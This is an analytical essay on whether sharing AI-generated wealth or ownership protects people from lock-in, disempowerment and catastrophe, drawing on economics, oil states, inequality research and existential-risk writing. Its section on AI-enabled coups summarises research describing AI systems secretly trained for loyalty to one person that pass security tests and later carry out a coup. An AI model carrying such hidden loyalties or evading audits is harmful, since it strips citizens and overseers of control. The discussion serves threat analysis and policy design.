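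All of this depends on AI making human labour unnecessary, which may not happen. Drago and Laine cite simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages collapse if machines take over the last human tasks. In another scenario from those simulations, the share of tasks only people can do falls steeply and then levels off, and wages drop but later recover. Drago and Laine also quote Matthew Barnett, who puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence before 2045 at about one in three. This is one person's guess, but even a much smaller chance would matter if the result were permanent.

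A basic income would interrupt part of this process, since people could still eat and companies would still have customers. But it would not give a government a new reason to care about its citizens, who would depend on its goodwill. Drago and Laine also doubt that governments would pay for a basic income, because a state that taxed its AI companies to do so might fall behind states that did not. They also cite economic modelling that suggests growth will be fast enough to fund one only after general-purpose robots arrive, which could be well after AI has taken many office jobs.

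Even their best case is a kind of lock-in. They imagine a much richer and more unequal Norway in which everyone lives well, but the people who owned a lot of capital when AI replaced labour keep that advantage permanently. A basic income could exist in such a world, and might even make it more stable.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a human elite usually ends up in control, at least for a while. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think the elite could lose control too. They think economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them through votes, strikes and boycotts. The larger reason, in their view, is that these systems have never been able to run without human workers, customers, officials and soldiers.

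AI could remove that dependence one job at a time. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision is slower than rivals that let AI decide, so it hands more decisions to AI or loses business. Governments face similar pressure from other governments. Companies that grow rich this way can then lobby for rules that favour further automation and build public support for it. Each AI system may do exactly what its user asks while people as a whole lose their influence.

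Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may get richer while their share of economic power shrinks. Suppose people receive 60 percent of an economy's income. If the economy grew tenfold while their income doubled, they would be twice as rich but receive 12 percent of the total. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. This is one way disempowerment could end in extinction.

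Sharing income could prevent absolute disempowerment if the payments kept up with the price of scarce resources. A fixed basic income might not keep up, because the growth that funded it could also make land and energy more expensive. A guaranteed share of total output would be safer. Neither would necessarily prevent relative disempowerment. As Kulveit and colleagues describe it, people may live comfortably on a basic income or returns from capital while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions.

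Kulveit and colleagues also argue that redistribution could make politics worse. A government funded by its citizens' taxes depends on their work and cooperation. If it instead distributes wealth produced by AI, citizens depend on the government, which gains economic leverage over them just when it has less reason to listen to them. They still recommend progressive taxes on AI revenue, partly to pay for human participation in important sectors, but they expect measures that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps.

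*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like this one for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment could instead cause enough political upheaval to slow or stop AI development. This is a reasonable doubt about the gradual story, but it isn't very reassuring, since upheaval has often brought dictators to power.

### AI-enabled coups

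A small group could also take power quickly. Plotters have always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or reveal the plot. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe several ways AI could remove this obstacle, even in an established democracy.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. The head of an AI project could secretly train its systems to be loyal to one person, so that military robots pass security tests and later carry out a coup. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking, weapons design and persuasion until nobody could resist.

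Drago and Laine are less sure that AI makes coups easier. Plotters would need fewer accomplices, but engineers can write permissions into an automated army's code, which may be harder to get around than social norms. This might protect a government from its generals, but it would do less to protect citizens from their own leader or from the company that wrote the code.

Sharing income would do almost nothing to stop a coup of this kind. The plotters could keep every payment going, and doing so would probably help them. Davidson and colleagues propose rules against misusing AI, audits for secret loyalties and closer government oversight of AI projects. They also propose two measures that share capability instead of money: governments would buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and developers would give several parties access to their most capable models.

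### Who can stop the payments?

Income is weak protection against lock-in mainly because whoever pays it can withdraw it. A ruler who cares only about wealth and power will keep paying as long as they would lose more by stopping. That loss depends on how much harm people can do in return by striking, withholding taxes, voting the ruler out or rebelling. Automation weakens most of these threats. People also need more leverage to protect a larger basic income, because the ruler would save more by stopping it.

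This is a strong objection, but it also seems to imply that governments would neglect pensioners. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work but still receive large transfers, because they vote, younger people expect to retire one day, and most people think it is right to support them. Votes and moral norms can evidently protect a transfer even when its recipients have little economic leverage.

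But pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials who would object if the government ignored an election. It is much less clear that votes would protect anyone if the government needed none of those people. A basic income might be safe while democracy lasts, but it would do little to preserve democracy.

### The evidence from oil states

The closest real comparison is a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens' work. Such states have varied widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had long-ruling autocrats and resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, still above the sub-Saharan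 African average of 89.

Eibl and Hertog (2024), in *From Rents to Welfare*, try to explain this contrast. They argue that rulers of oil states generally prefer to keep the money, but use welfare to win people over when a movement threatens to overthrow the system, as happened in Oman in the 1960s and 1970s. They tested this on oil-rich and oil-poor countries around the world with two methods. Difference-in-differences regressions compare how welfare changed in countries that faced such threats with how it changed elsewhere. The generalised synthetic control method uses data from unthreatened countries to estimate how welfare would have changed in a threatened country without the threat.

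If Eibl and Hertog are right, people get transfers because they have leverage, rather than gaining leverage from transfers. That would weaken the claim that distribution alone protects people. It would also be worrying for a future with powerful AI, because surveillance and armed drones could make revolts easier to detect and defeat. Drago and Laine add that a regime that gives in to a threat can return to repression later. Generosity can also end without repression. Gulf governments have introduced new taxes and cut subsidies that supported their citizens for generations, to reduce their deficits.

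The size of the transfer may matter as well. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) concludes that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, but a small share can trigger it. This may be because a little money helps people fight without giving them much to lose. The paper also finds that payments made directly to people prevent conflict better than payments to regional governments. Both findings count in favour of a generous basic income, although preventing violence is different from preventing tyranny.

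Researchers dispute whether oil makes countries less democratic. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reports that hundreds of studies have looked for political effects of resource wealth since 2001. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined the results of 29 studies and found that oil is associated with less democracy. The link was large enough to matter but varied a lot between regions and institutions. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over time, using data from as early as 1861. They found that oil income had, if anything, a positive effect on democracy, according to the summary in *Oil Price Shocks, Income, and Democracy* (Brückner, Ciccone and Tesei).

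Researchers disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Oil states differ from other states in many ways, and many are in the Middle East and North Africa, where autocracy may have other historical causes. Following one country over time avoids some of this problem, but the results do not always favour the sceptics. In a group of 36 countries, democracy scores rose after oil production had peaked. Authoritarian governments also publish less data, so studies that exclude countries with incomplete records lose many of the most important cases.

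The most useful evidence for technoprogressives comes from countries that were already democratic when they found oil. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had a capable, honest civil service. By 2025 its public wealth fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person.

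Norway's experience is somewhat reassuring because the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, is also an established democracy. But oil provides only about 30 percent of the Norwegian state's revenue. Norway still needs its citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and no oil state has been able to automate its army. The evidence supports building strong institutions before the wealth arrives, but it can't show whether they would survive once the state no longer needed its people.

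### Sharing ownership before the gains arrive

Technoprogressives can reply that their plan always included more than a monthly payment. Hughes, for instance, also wants antitrust action and stronger labour rights. Such measures are called predistribution, which means shaping ownership, bargaining rights and access before gains arise, instead of taxing and transferring them afterwards.

David Wood gives the most detailed technoprogressive list of these measures on his blog, dw2, in July 2026. He worries that AI could weaken the tax revenue, bargaining power and civic participation that have kept governments accountable, and he proposes candidate replacements:

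- **Broad ownership of capital.** Options include public wealth funds, a grant of capital for everyone, public stakes in important AI infrastructure, and dividends from data or computing power that people receive as owners instead of as welfare claimants.
- **A renewed tax base.** Governments would rely less on wages and more on monopoly profits, capital gains, land, natural resources and the use of scarce computing power.
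- **New countervailing organisations.** These could be unions of consumers or technology users, professional associations that set enforceable standards, publicly run computing centres, or coalitions of states that still have some market power.
- **Protected funding.** Regulators, research bodies and public-interest media would have endowments or dedicated levies, so that they did not depend on the companies they watch.

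Wood treats predistribution as another candidate and does not assume that any one of these mechanisms would be enough. The case for ownership is the clearest, because a government can cut a basic income in its next budget but would have to confiscate citizens' shares to take them away. Courts can block confiscation, and other owners have reason to resist it because their own property could be next.

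This protection might not last. Korinek and Stiglitz, whose work Kulveit and colleagues discuss, considered the possibility that people who could no longer compete with AI would be too weak to preserve their property rights. The protection also depends on who holds the shares. A government that ran a single fund would control both the dividends and the votes attached to the shares, which would greatly help an aspiring dictator. Citizens who held shares directly, or through several independent funds, would be harder to coerce. But if they could sell their shares, many probably would, and ownership might become concentrated again.

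Kulveit and colleagues also point to Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital does not preserve power when technology is advancing fast. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Drago and Laine expect almost the opposite, that the people who own capital when AI replaces labour will keep their advantage permanently. The outcome may depend on whether the old owners also buy into the new industries. A public fund would need to keep acquiring stakes in new companies as well as keeping its old ones.

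A citizens' fund loses influence if it pays out its returns while other owners reinvest theirs. Suppose the fund owns half the economy and pays out everything it earns, while the owners of the other half reinvest and grow their holdings by 10 percent a year. After 20 years, the fund would own only about 13 percent of the economy. Its members might have received excellent dividends the whole time without noticing how much influence they had lost. A fund meant to prevent lock-in therefore has to save a good part of its income, which leaves less to pay out as a basic income.

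Bargaining rights look like a weaker foundation because they work best when employers need workers. Hughes concedes that any rights workers win will speed up automation. The organisations on Wood's list could avoid this problem if they controlled something AI companies cannot do without, such as electricity, chips or permission to build. Wood includes democratic control of infrastructure bottlenecks for this purpose.

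Drago and Laine argue in The Intelligence Curse that institutional reforms alone will not be stable, because incentives will keep undermining them. They want developers to spread technology that keeps people economically useful, so that governments and companies still have a reason to invest in them. This does more than sharing ownership to address the underlying incentives, but it may not be possible if AI eventually does everything better than people, and spreading powerful tools has its own dangers.

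Any of these plans would have to start early. Wood wants governments, legislatures, unions and professional bodies to build the new arrangements while they still have the authority and resources. People have the most leverage to demand a share while companies still need their work, but at that stage the gains are smaller and the danger is easy to dismiss. Drago and Laine also cite discouraging historical evidence from *The Great Leveler*, which attributes past large reductions in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and hardly ever to deliberate political choice.

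### How would anyone know that time was running out?

Wood proposes watching for signs that the opportunity to act is closing. In the labour market, these are a sustained fall in entry-level hiring for jobs that AI can do, profits or output growing faster than employment and wages, and a falling labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers). The political signs are that the main beneficiaries of AI become harder to tax, and that ownership of wealth, computing power, data and influence becomes more concentrated. He would also watch for governments losing expert staff and public confidence, and for public institutions relying more on money from the companies they govern.

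Wood gives no figures or thresholds for these signs and says researchers should develop them urgently. The labour share at least has a long record for comparison. Kulveit and colleagues, citing data available at the end of 2024, put it at around 60 percent of American GDP and describe it as remarkably stable for over a century. A lasting fall well below that level would be notable, although globalisation, weaker unions or a change in measurement could also cause one.

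Drago and Laine suggest looking at where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. By their figures, natural resources provide about a third of state revenue in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. They think the intelligence curse will be taking hold when other countries' revenues start to look like those of resource states.

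This test conflicts with one of Wood's remedies. If governments shifted taxes from wages to AI profits, as he suggests, their revenue would look more like a rentier state's. The taxes would fund the sharing of gains but also make the state depend on a few very large companies. A government might then hesitate to shut down a dangerous project that paid for its hospitals. Taxes on land, or on many firms that use AI, would reduce this dependence.

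The economic signs also give little warning of coups. A small group could train AI systems to be secretly loyal to it while wages, employment and tax revenue all looked normal. Auditing the systems would give much better warning.

### If machines make the decisions

Even wide ownership might not keep people in control, because owners do not always decide how their property is used. In a large company, shareholders elect directors, who appoint managers, who run the business. Drago and Laine speculate that AI could replace staff from the bottom up, including the chief executive, until some boards find that their companies perform best with no human employees. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI labour could be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee, and suggest that some AI systems may in effect own themselves. Every citizen could then hold an equal share of the economy and collect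 a dividend, but have no real say in whether it produced medicine or more data centres.

The owners could vote to replace an AI manager, but they would probably need other AI systems to tell them whether it was doing a good job. This could work if those advisers served the owners faithfully. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests and can keep up with events. Broad ownership therefore depends on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

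Kulveit and colleagues argue that alignment would not be enough, because competition can take an economy somewhere nobody chose even when every AI system follows its instructions. A company whose AI manager put human needs ahead of growth would lose ground to companies that put growth first. Broad ownership might help a little. A fund that owned part of every company in a country would have less reason to encourage them to cut out human approval, because it would gain nothing overall when one took business from another. Its companies would still have to compete with companies abroad.

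Governments could restrict AI's right to own assets or require human approval for critical decisions. Wood's list of commitments also includes a requirement that people be able to correct high-stakes systems and withdraw authority from them. Kulveit and colleagues support such limits but warn that they will often mean giving up economic value, which gives companies a reason to evade them and countries a reason to refuse them. If only some countries accepted this loss, the most powerful economies could end up being those whose people had the least control.

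## Do more equal societies handle catastrophic risks better?

A fairer society could be better at avoiding and surviving disasters, even if wide ownership does not keep people in control of powerful machines. People who feel fairly treated might trust public institutions more, follow emergency rules more willingly and have fewer reasons to turn to violence. A rich elite might take risks that fall mainly on everyone else. These claims are partly about existing societies, so researchers can compare them with evidence from those societies.

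### Inequality and democratic erosion

The best statistical evidence is about democracy. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) examines what predicted democratic erosion in 92 countries between 1995 and 2020. In democratic erosion, elected leaders weaken the courts, the press, the legislature or the fairness of elections. Rau and Stokes used expert ratings of each country's institutions to identify 23 periods of erosion in 22 countries, lasting nine years on average.

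They measured income inequality after taxes and benefits with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 100 when one person has all of it. In their simplest model, a country as equal as Sweden, with a Gini of 26.4, has a 4 percent chance of being in a period of erosion in any given year. At the American level of 38.4 the chance is 8.4 percent, and for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data, it is 31 percent.

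The link between inequality and democratic erosion held in more than 100 versions of the analysis, including some that measured inequality by wealth instead of income. It also held when Rau and Stokes compared each country with itself over time, so fixed features such as geography or colonial history can't fully explain it. National wealth had a weaker and less consistent link with erosion, and old democracies were no safer than young ones. Political polarisation probably explains part of the pattern, since people who despise the other party are more willing to let their own leaders break the rules. But inequality still predicted erosion among countries that were equally polarised.

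The main weakness is that the roughly 1,900 yearly observations include only 23 episodes. Something else that changes over time alongside inequality, such as the loss of industrial jobs, could be causing some of the erosion. Other researchers have questioned whether expert ratings accurately capture trends in democracy. Schechtl (2025) describes the research linking inequality to democratic erosion as inconclusive, partly because most of it compares countries with one another and uses income instead of wealth.

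Rau and Stokes recommend reducing inequality, but two of their cases complicate that advice. Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador both weakened democracy while incomes in their countries became more equal.

Democratic erosion matters for existential safety because courts, journalists and legislators can expose a dangerous project or force a government to act on a warning. This is a reasonable inference, but Rau and Stokes did not study how eroding democracies handle disasters.

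### Trust and inequality during COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic tested almost every country's response to the same threat. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) compared infection and death rates in 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. Official scores for pandemic preparedness hardly predicted how well countries did. Trust in government and trust between people predicted infections better. The researchers estimated that the world might have had 13 percent fewer infections if every country had had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, and 40 percent fewer with Denmark's level of trust between people.

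Those estimates assume that trust caused the difference, which the study could not establish. High-trust countries also tend to have less corruption and better public services. The researchers also had to estimate infections, because many countries did too little testing to count them.

*The Trouble with Trust* (Elgar, Stefaniak and Wohl, 2020) tracked Covid-19 deaths in 84 countries for 30 days after each country's tenth death, adjusting for population size, age and wealth. More unequal countries had more deaths, and countries where people had more confidence in state institutions had fewer. But countries where people trusted one another more had more deaths, perhaps because sociable people spread the virus before anyone told them to stay at home. A month is a short period, and the results may depend on where the virus happened to arrive first.

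Policy could outweigh these social conditions. Sweden is about as equal and trusting as Norway, Finland and Denmark, but it imposed looser restrictions in the spring of 2020 and had several times as many Covid deaths per person that year. By most estimates, its excess deaths over the whole pandemic were low by European standards, so how well it did depends on the period measured. Either way, trust helps most when the government asks people to take the right precautions.

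*COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of research on the pandemic's political effects, describes studies which found that leaders in Hungary, India and El Salvador used the crisis to expand their powers. This was less likely to happen in countries with a stronger rule of law and better elections. The finding fits the technoprogressive emphasis on building accountable institutions before a crisis, although it is evidence about the rule of law, not income equality.

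### A model in which the elite eats everything

COVID-19 did not cause any society to collapse. *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)* (Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay, 2014) models collapse by adapting the equations biologists use for predators and prey, with people as the predators and natural resources as the prey. The population consists of commoners, who do all the productive work, and an elite, who do none of it but consume κ times as much per person.

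The model follows four quantities: the number of commoners (x_C), the number of elite members (x_E), nature (y) and stored wealth (w). Nature and wealth change according to these equations:

Change in nature = γy(λ − y) − δx_C·y

Change in wealth = δx_C·y − consumption by commoners − consumption by the elite

The first term is nature's regrowth, which is fastest when nature is at half of λ, its maximum size. γ sets the speed of regrowth. The second term is what commoners extract, and δ is the rate at which each commoner depletes nature. What they extract becomes wealth, which both commoners and the elite live on. When wealth runs low, everyone's consumption falls by the same proportion. Commoners normally consume just enough to subsist, so any cut leaves them hungry. If each member of the elite normally consumes 100 times as much, the elite doesn't go hungry until consumption falls below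 1 percent of normal.

Motesharrei and colleagues ran the model with different levels of inequality and depletion:

| Society | Depletion per worker, compared with the best level for an equal society | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No elite | 1 times | Population settles at the highest sustainable level |
| No elite | 2.5 times | Population overshoots, then settles at a lower level |
| No elite | 4 times | Repeated collapses and recoveries |
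| No elite | 5.5 times | Permanent collapse |
| Elite consuming 100 times as much | 1 time | Commoners die out, then the elite; nature recovers |
| Elite consuming 100 times as much | 15 times | Permanent collapse of people and nature |

In the fifth scenario, inequality alone destroys a society that uses nature sustainably. The society begins with 100 commoners and an elite of one thousandth of a person. For about 500 years it looks almost exactly like the equal society that survives. But the elite is always well fed, and in this model a well-fed population grows by 2 percent a year. By about year 700 the elite would consume as much as 75,000 commoners do, which is the most the land can support. The commoners starve, and then the elite does too, because nobody is left to feed it.

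This result follows almost directly from the assumptions. Both classes have a birth rate of 3 percent a year, and their death rate rises from 1 percent when they are well fed to 7 percent in a famine. The commoner population stops growing when hunger raises its death rate to 3 percent, which happens at two thirds of subsistence. With rations cut by the same proportion, an elite member still gets 67 times subsistence, so the elite population keeps growing. With equal birth rates, no stable population can include both classes if one consumes even slightly more than the other.

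Motesharrei and colleagues did find a stable unequal society in their model, with an elite that consumes ten times as much as the commoners. To get it, they had to set the commoners' birth rate at 6.5 percent and the elite's at 2 percent. It is hard to say that this society copes well with inequality, because the commoners live permanently on a twelfth of subsistence and 6.5 percent of them die every year.

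Real elites don't usually multiply until they run out of food, and birth rates in most countries have fallen as people have become richer. Real commoners can also revolt, emigrate or vote for higher taxes, but inequality in the model never changes. Motesharrei and colleagues say they intended the model for "thought experiments", not to describe actual cases. They compare one type of collapse with the Maya and another with Easter Island, but did not fit the model to data from either. In *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (2024), Moreno-Mayar and colleagues found no genetic sign of a population crash on Easter Island before Europeans arrived.

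A model like this can show that a mechanism is coherent, but not that it has operated in history. That would take historical evidence, such as signs that elites grew and commoners went hungry before a collapse, while resources were still plentiful. The more useful lesson for technoprogressives may be that, in the model, equal societies also collapse if they deplete nature fast enough, so equality does not remove the need for limits on dangerous activity.

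### Kemp's history of fallen states

Luke Kemp, a researcher associated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes the historical argument in his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He examines 324 cases, from Bronze Age empires to the disintegration of Somalia. He uses "Goliath" to mean a society that a dominant group controls through violence and extraction. *The Cost of Greatness* (Kilian, 2025) explains the conditions that Kemp thinks produce Goliaths. Farming created grain and livestock that rulers could seize, metal gave them weapons they could monopolise, and deserts or seas stopped their subjects from leaving.

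Kemp argues that these societies create their own weaknesses. Prosperity leads elites to compete for status, capture the state and enrich themselves. Citizens who no longer feel solidarity then fail to respond to a drought, epidemic or invasion. He therefore sees inequality as the "constant variable" behind collapse, according to the Irish Times' review, also titled *Goliath's Curse* (2025). By his count, states lasted 326 years on average, and the largest empires only 155.

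If nearly every large state was unequal, and every past state eventually ended, then inequality will be present at nearly every collapse whether or not it caused any of them. The way to test whether it contributes to collapse is to check whether more equal states lasted longer or recovered better from similar shocks.

In *Housing inequality and settlement persistence are associated across the archaeological record*, Lawrence, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on preindustrial settlements. They measured inequality by differences in house size and compared it with how long people lived at each site. More unequal settlements lasted slightly longer. After they adjusted for each settlement's size, position in the local hierarchy and region, the link was weak enough that chance could plausibly explain it.

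Lawrence and colleagues don't think inequality made settlements last. Large, complex centres were more diverse and could draw food and wealth from the surrounding countryside, which helped them survive but also made them more unequal. Among the smallest settlements in the hierarchy, the more unequal ones tended not to last as long. The data also include large, long-lived settlements with low inequality, such as Athens, Mohenjo-daro and Teotihuacan. However, house size is only a rough guide to wealth, and a settlement can last through several changes of government.

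Inequality of power may matter more than inequality of possessions. *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* cites research in which settlements with more unequal political leadership lasted slightly less long. Lawrence and colleagues mention a similar pattern in Mesoamerica, where cities with more collective government tended to survive longer. The effects are small, but they support technoprogressives who want to share decision-making as well as money.

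Reviewers of Kemp's book have other objections. Stephen Harold Riggins, a retired professor, thinks Kemp exaggerates the harm of inequality and says little about the cultural achievements of the societies he describes. In his Peace Magazine review, *Goliath's Curse* (2026), Riggins finds the section on the future the weakest, partly because past collapses may be a poor guide to the future. The Irish Times reviewer finds the book powerful but overconfident, and its remedies vague.

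Collapse in Kemp's sense also differs from existential catastrophe. He defines collapse by the loss of hierarchy, population density and energy use, and argues that ordinary people often gained from it. After the western Roman Empire fell, for instance, they ate better and grew taller. If so, a fragile state can be good for most of the people in it. Kemp thinks the next collapse would be different because nuclear weapons, climate change and global supply chains could make it permanent, and he puts the chance of a global collapse before 2100 at 20 to 50 percent. But that danger comes from features Bronze Age empires did not have, so their history is weak evidence about how much equality would reduce it.

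### Who decides which risks matter?

Kemp has also applied the argument about elites to the study of existential risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Kemp argue that a small, unrepresentative group has defined the field around its own values. They call the dominant view the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism with the belief that improving the far future is overwhelmingly important, and with a form of utilitarianism that favours creating very large numbers of happy people.

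These values affect what counts as a catastrophe. Some definitions of existential risk include a future in which humanity survives comfortably but never develops its full technological potential. Many people would not consider that a disaster and might strongly object to taking risks with AI or biotechnology to avoid it. Cremer and Kemp also worry that fear of extinction could justify mass surveillance or emergency powers. They want researchers to separate the study of extinction from particular views about an ideal future, and to involve many more people in deciding which risks are acceptable.

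Their reasons are that people have a right to a say in risks to their own lives, and that a narrow group is more likely to share blind spots and make large mistakes. Only the second reason bears on safety. It is plausible, but nobody has shown that wider participation produces better decisions about extinction in particular. Kemp's favourite model is the citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that hears evidence and makes recommendations. Ireland used one before its referendum on abortion. That was a moral question on which citizens already had relevant experience, whereas the safety of an unfamiliar virus experiment depends much more on technical knowledge. On dw2, Wood calls for both democratic legitimacy and relevant competence, and doubts that experts can keep the public's trust if people see the process as unfair.

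Other researchers give reasons to care about extinction that don't require techno-utopian values. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord appeals to the interests of people alive now and to obligations to past generations, as well as to the future. Shulman and Thornley (2023), in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on prevention, because a catastrophe would kill so many living citizens. They think democratic governments should use this standard and not impose sacrifices that only committed longtermists would accept. This answers part of the complaint, since it bases policy on voters' own interests, but it leaves open who estimates the probabilities.

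Voters may also neglect people who cannot vote. Future generations have the most to lose from extinction, and they have no representatives. *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (John and MacAskill, 2021) proposes citizens' assemblies to consider future generations' interests. So people on both sides of this dispute support assemblies, although they may hope for different conclusions.

### Grievance, poverty and terrorism

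Carrico hoped that a basic income would reduce the anger that modern weapons make so dangerous, but research on terrorism gives this idea only limited support. In *Education, Poverty and Terrorism*, Krueger and Malečková (2003) compared 129 Hezbollah fighters who had died in action with Lebanese people of similar age. About 28 percent of the fighters came from poor families, compared with 33 percent of the population, and 47 percent had attended at least secondary school, compared with 38 percent of the population.

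This doesn't prove that poverty is irrelevant. Bueno de Mesquita pointed out in *The Quality of Terror* (2005) that terrorist groups can choose among volunteers and prefer capable ones. A recession could therefore produce many more volunteers while the people who carry out attacks remain fairly well educated. A sample of dead fighters from one organisation can't distinguish this from poverty having no effect.

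Comparisons between countries avoid this problem but introduce others, since countries differ in many ways that affect both income and violence. *Poverty, Political Freedom, and the Roots of Terrorism* (Abadie, 2006) found that poorer countries did not face a significantly higher risk of terrorism once it accounted for other characteristics such as political freedom. Countries with an intermediate level of freedom faced more risk than firm dictatorships or full democracies.

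Inequality predicts terrorism somewhat better than poverty does. Piazza (2011) found more domestic terrorism in countries where minorities suffered economic discrimination. *Income Inequality, Redistribution and Domestic Terrorism* (Krieger and Meierrieks, 2019) studied 113 countries between 1984 and 2012 and found more domestic terrorism in more unequal countries and less in those that redistributed more. So Carrico may be right about ordinary political violence, especially if redistribution reaches excluded groups.

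However, ordinary political violence is a poor guide to attempts to kill everyone. The closest case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group whose leader predicted an apocalypse. In 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. They had also tried to make biological weapons. In 1993 they sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but they used a harmless vaccine strain.

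Aum recruited scientists and doctors from some of Japan's best universities. Seiichi Endo, who led much of its biological work, had studied at Kyoto University, and one of the subway attackers had studied physics at the University of Tokyo. Japan was then a rich and fairly equal country with universal healthcare. Aum's members were looking for spiritual meaning and obeyed a charismatic leader, and a guaranteed income would not have changed either. One case is weak evidence of how often this happens. But a plot to cause extinction needs only a few skilled people, so a policy could reduce average grievance and still not reach the few who might carry one out.

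### Equal states with dangerous weapons

Governments have run the largest programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, and equality at home has not reliably prevented them. Sweden worked on nuclear weapons for about two decades after the Second World War before abandoning the effort. The Soviet Union had fairly low income inequality by most estimates, but it secretly employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them. The more unequal United States had ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. South Africa, then under apartheid and among the most unequal countries in the world, built six nuclear weapons and later dismantled them.

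These cases count against the idea that equal incomes alone make a state cautious. They are weaker evidence against the usual technoprogressive claim, which combines equality with democracy, because Soviet citizens had no free press or elections to help them discover and stop the programme. Sweden had both equality and democracy, so it is a better test of that claim. Public opposition helped end its nuclear project, but so did the project's cost and the country's strategic situation. These states are too few, and their circumstances too different, to show how much equality contributed.

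The evidence links inequality and low confidence in institutions to weaker democracies and to some worse outcomes in emergencies. Nobody has measured an effect on extinction risk, which would require those harms to make extinction more likely. Suppose the link Rau and Stokes found is entirely causal, and moving from Sweden's inequality to America's raises the annual chance of democratic erosion from 4 to 8.4 percent. If an eroding democracy were twice as likely as a healthy one to cause an existential disaster, the country's overall contribution to the risk would rise by about 4 percent. If it were ten times as likely, the contribution would rise by 29 percent. The value of equality for survival depends heavily on that multiplier, which the studies of democracy, pandemics and ancient settlements do not estimate.

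## Does wider access to powerful technology create new dangers?

If a plot to cause extinction needs only a few skilled people, a policy that gives powerful technology to everyone also gives it to them. This is the strongest objection to equal access, and it holds even if technoprogressives are right about inequality. It applies to dual-use technology, which has both beneficial and destructive uses, but hardly to something like spectacles.

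### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the technoprogressives' think tank, makes the best-known version of the objection in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and he thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

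He asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. In reality, the material for nuclear weapons is so difficult and expensive to produce that only nine states have the weapons, and as far as anyone knows no private group ever has. In his alternative history, a science student could build one from common materials. Governments would try to keep the method secret, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover it. Sooner or later, a few people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom, or to see what would happen.

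The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global problems of cooperation, particularly when national security is at stake.
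- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He calls these few the "apocalyptic residual," and they need not belong to any movement. He claims only that for almost any act, however cruel or self-defeating, a large enough population will include someone who chooses it.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity might recover from a disaster of that size, so the hypothesis could be true even if no technology ever threatened human survival. He mentions a stricter version about existential catastrophe but does not defend it separately.

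He describes four types of vulnerability, and wider access would affect them differently. In the "easy nukes" type, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual alone makes devastation extremely likely. Wider access makes this type worse almost by definition. The more destructive a single attack is, the harder the technology can be to use and still pose this danger. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a weapon that could damage one city, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort could kill billions, one success would be enough to cause the devastation he describes.

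The other types don't depend on unusual people. In "safe first strike", powerful actors have an incentive to cause mass destruction, for instance because whoever attacks first escapes retaliation. Developers who race recklessly for a prize face a similar incentive. Spreading the technology adds actors who might act on the incentive, but sharing the winnings might weaken it. In "worse global warming", many people each do slight damage because it is cheap or convenient, and the total is devastating. Equal access to a polluting technology could cause this even if everyone meant well.

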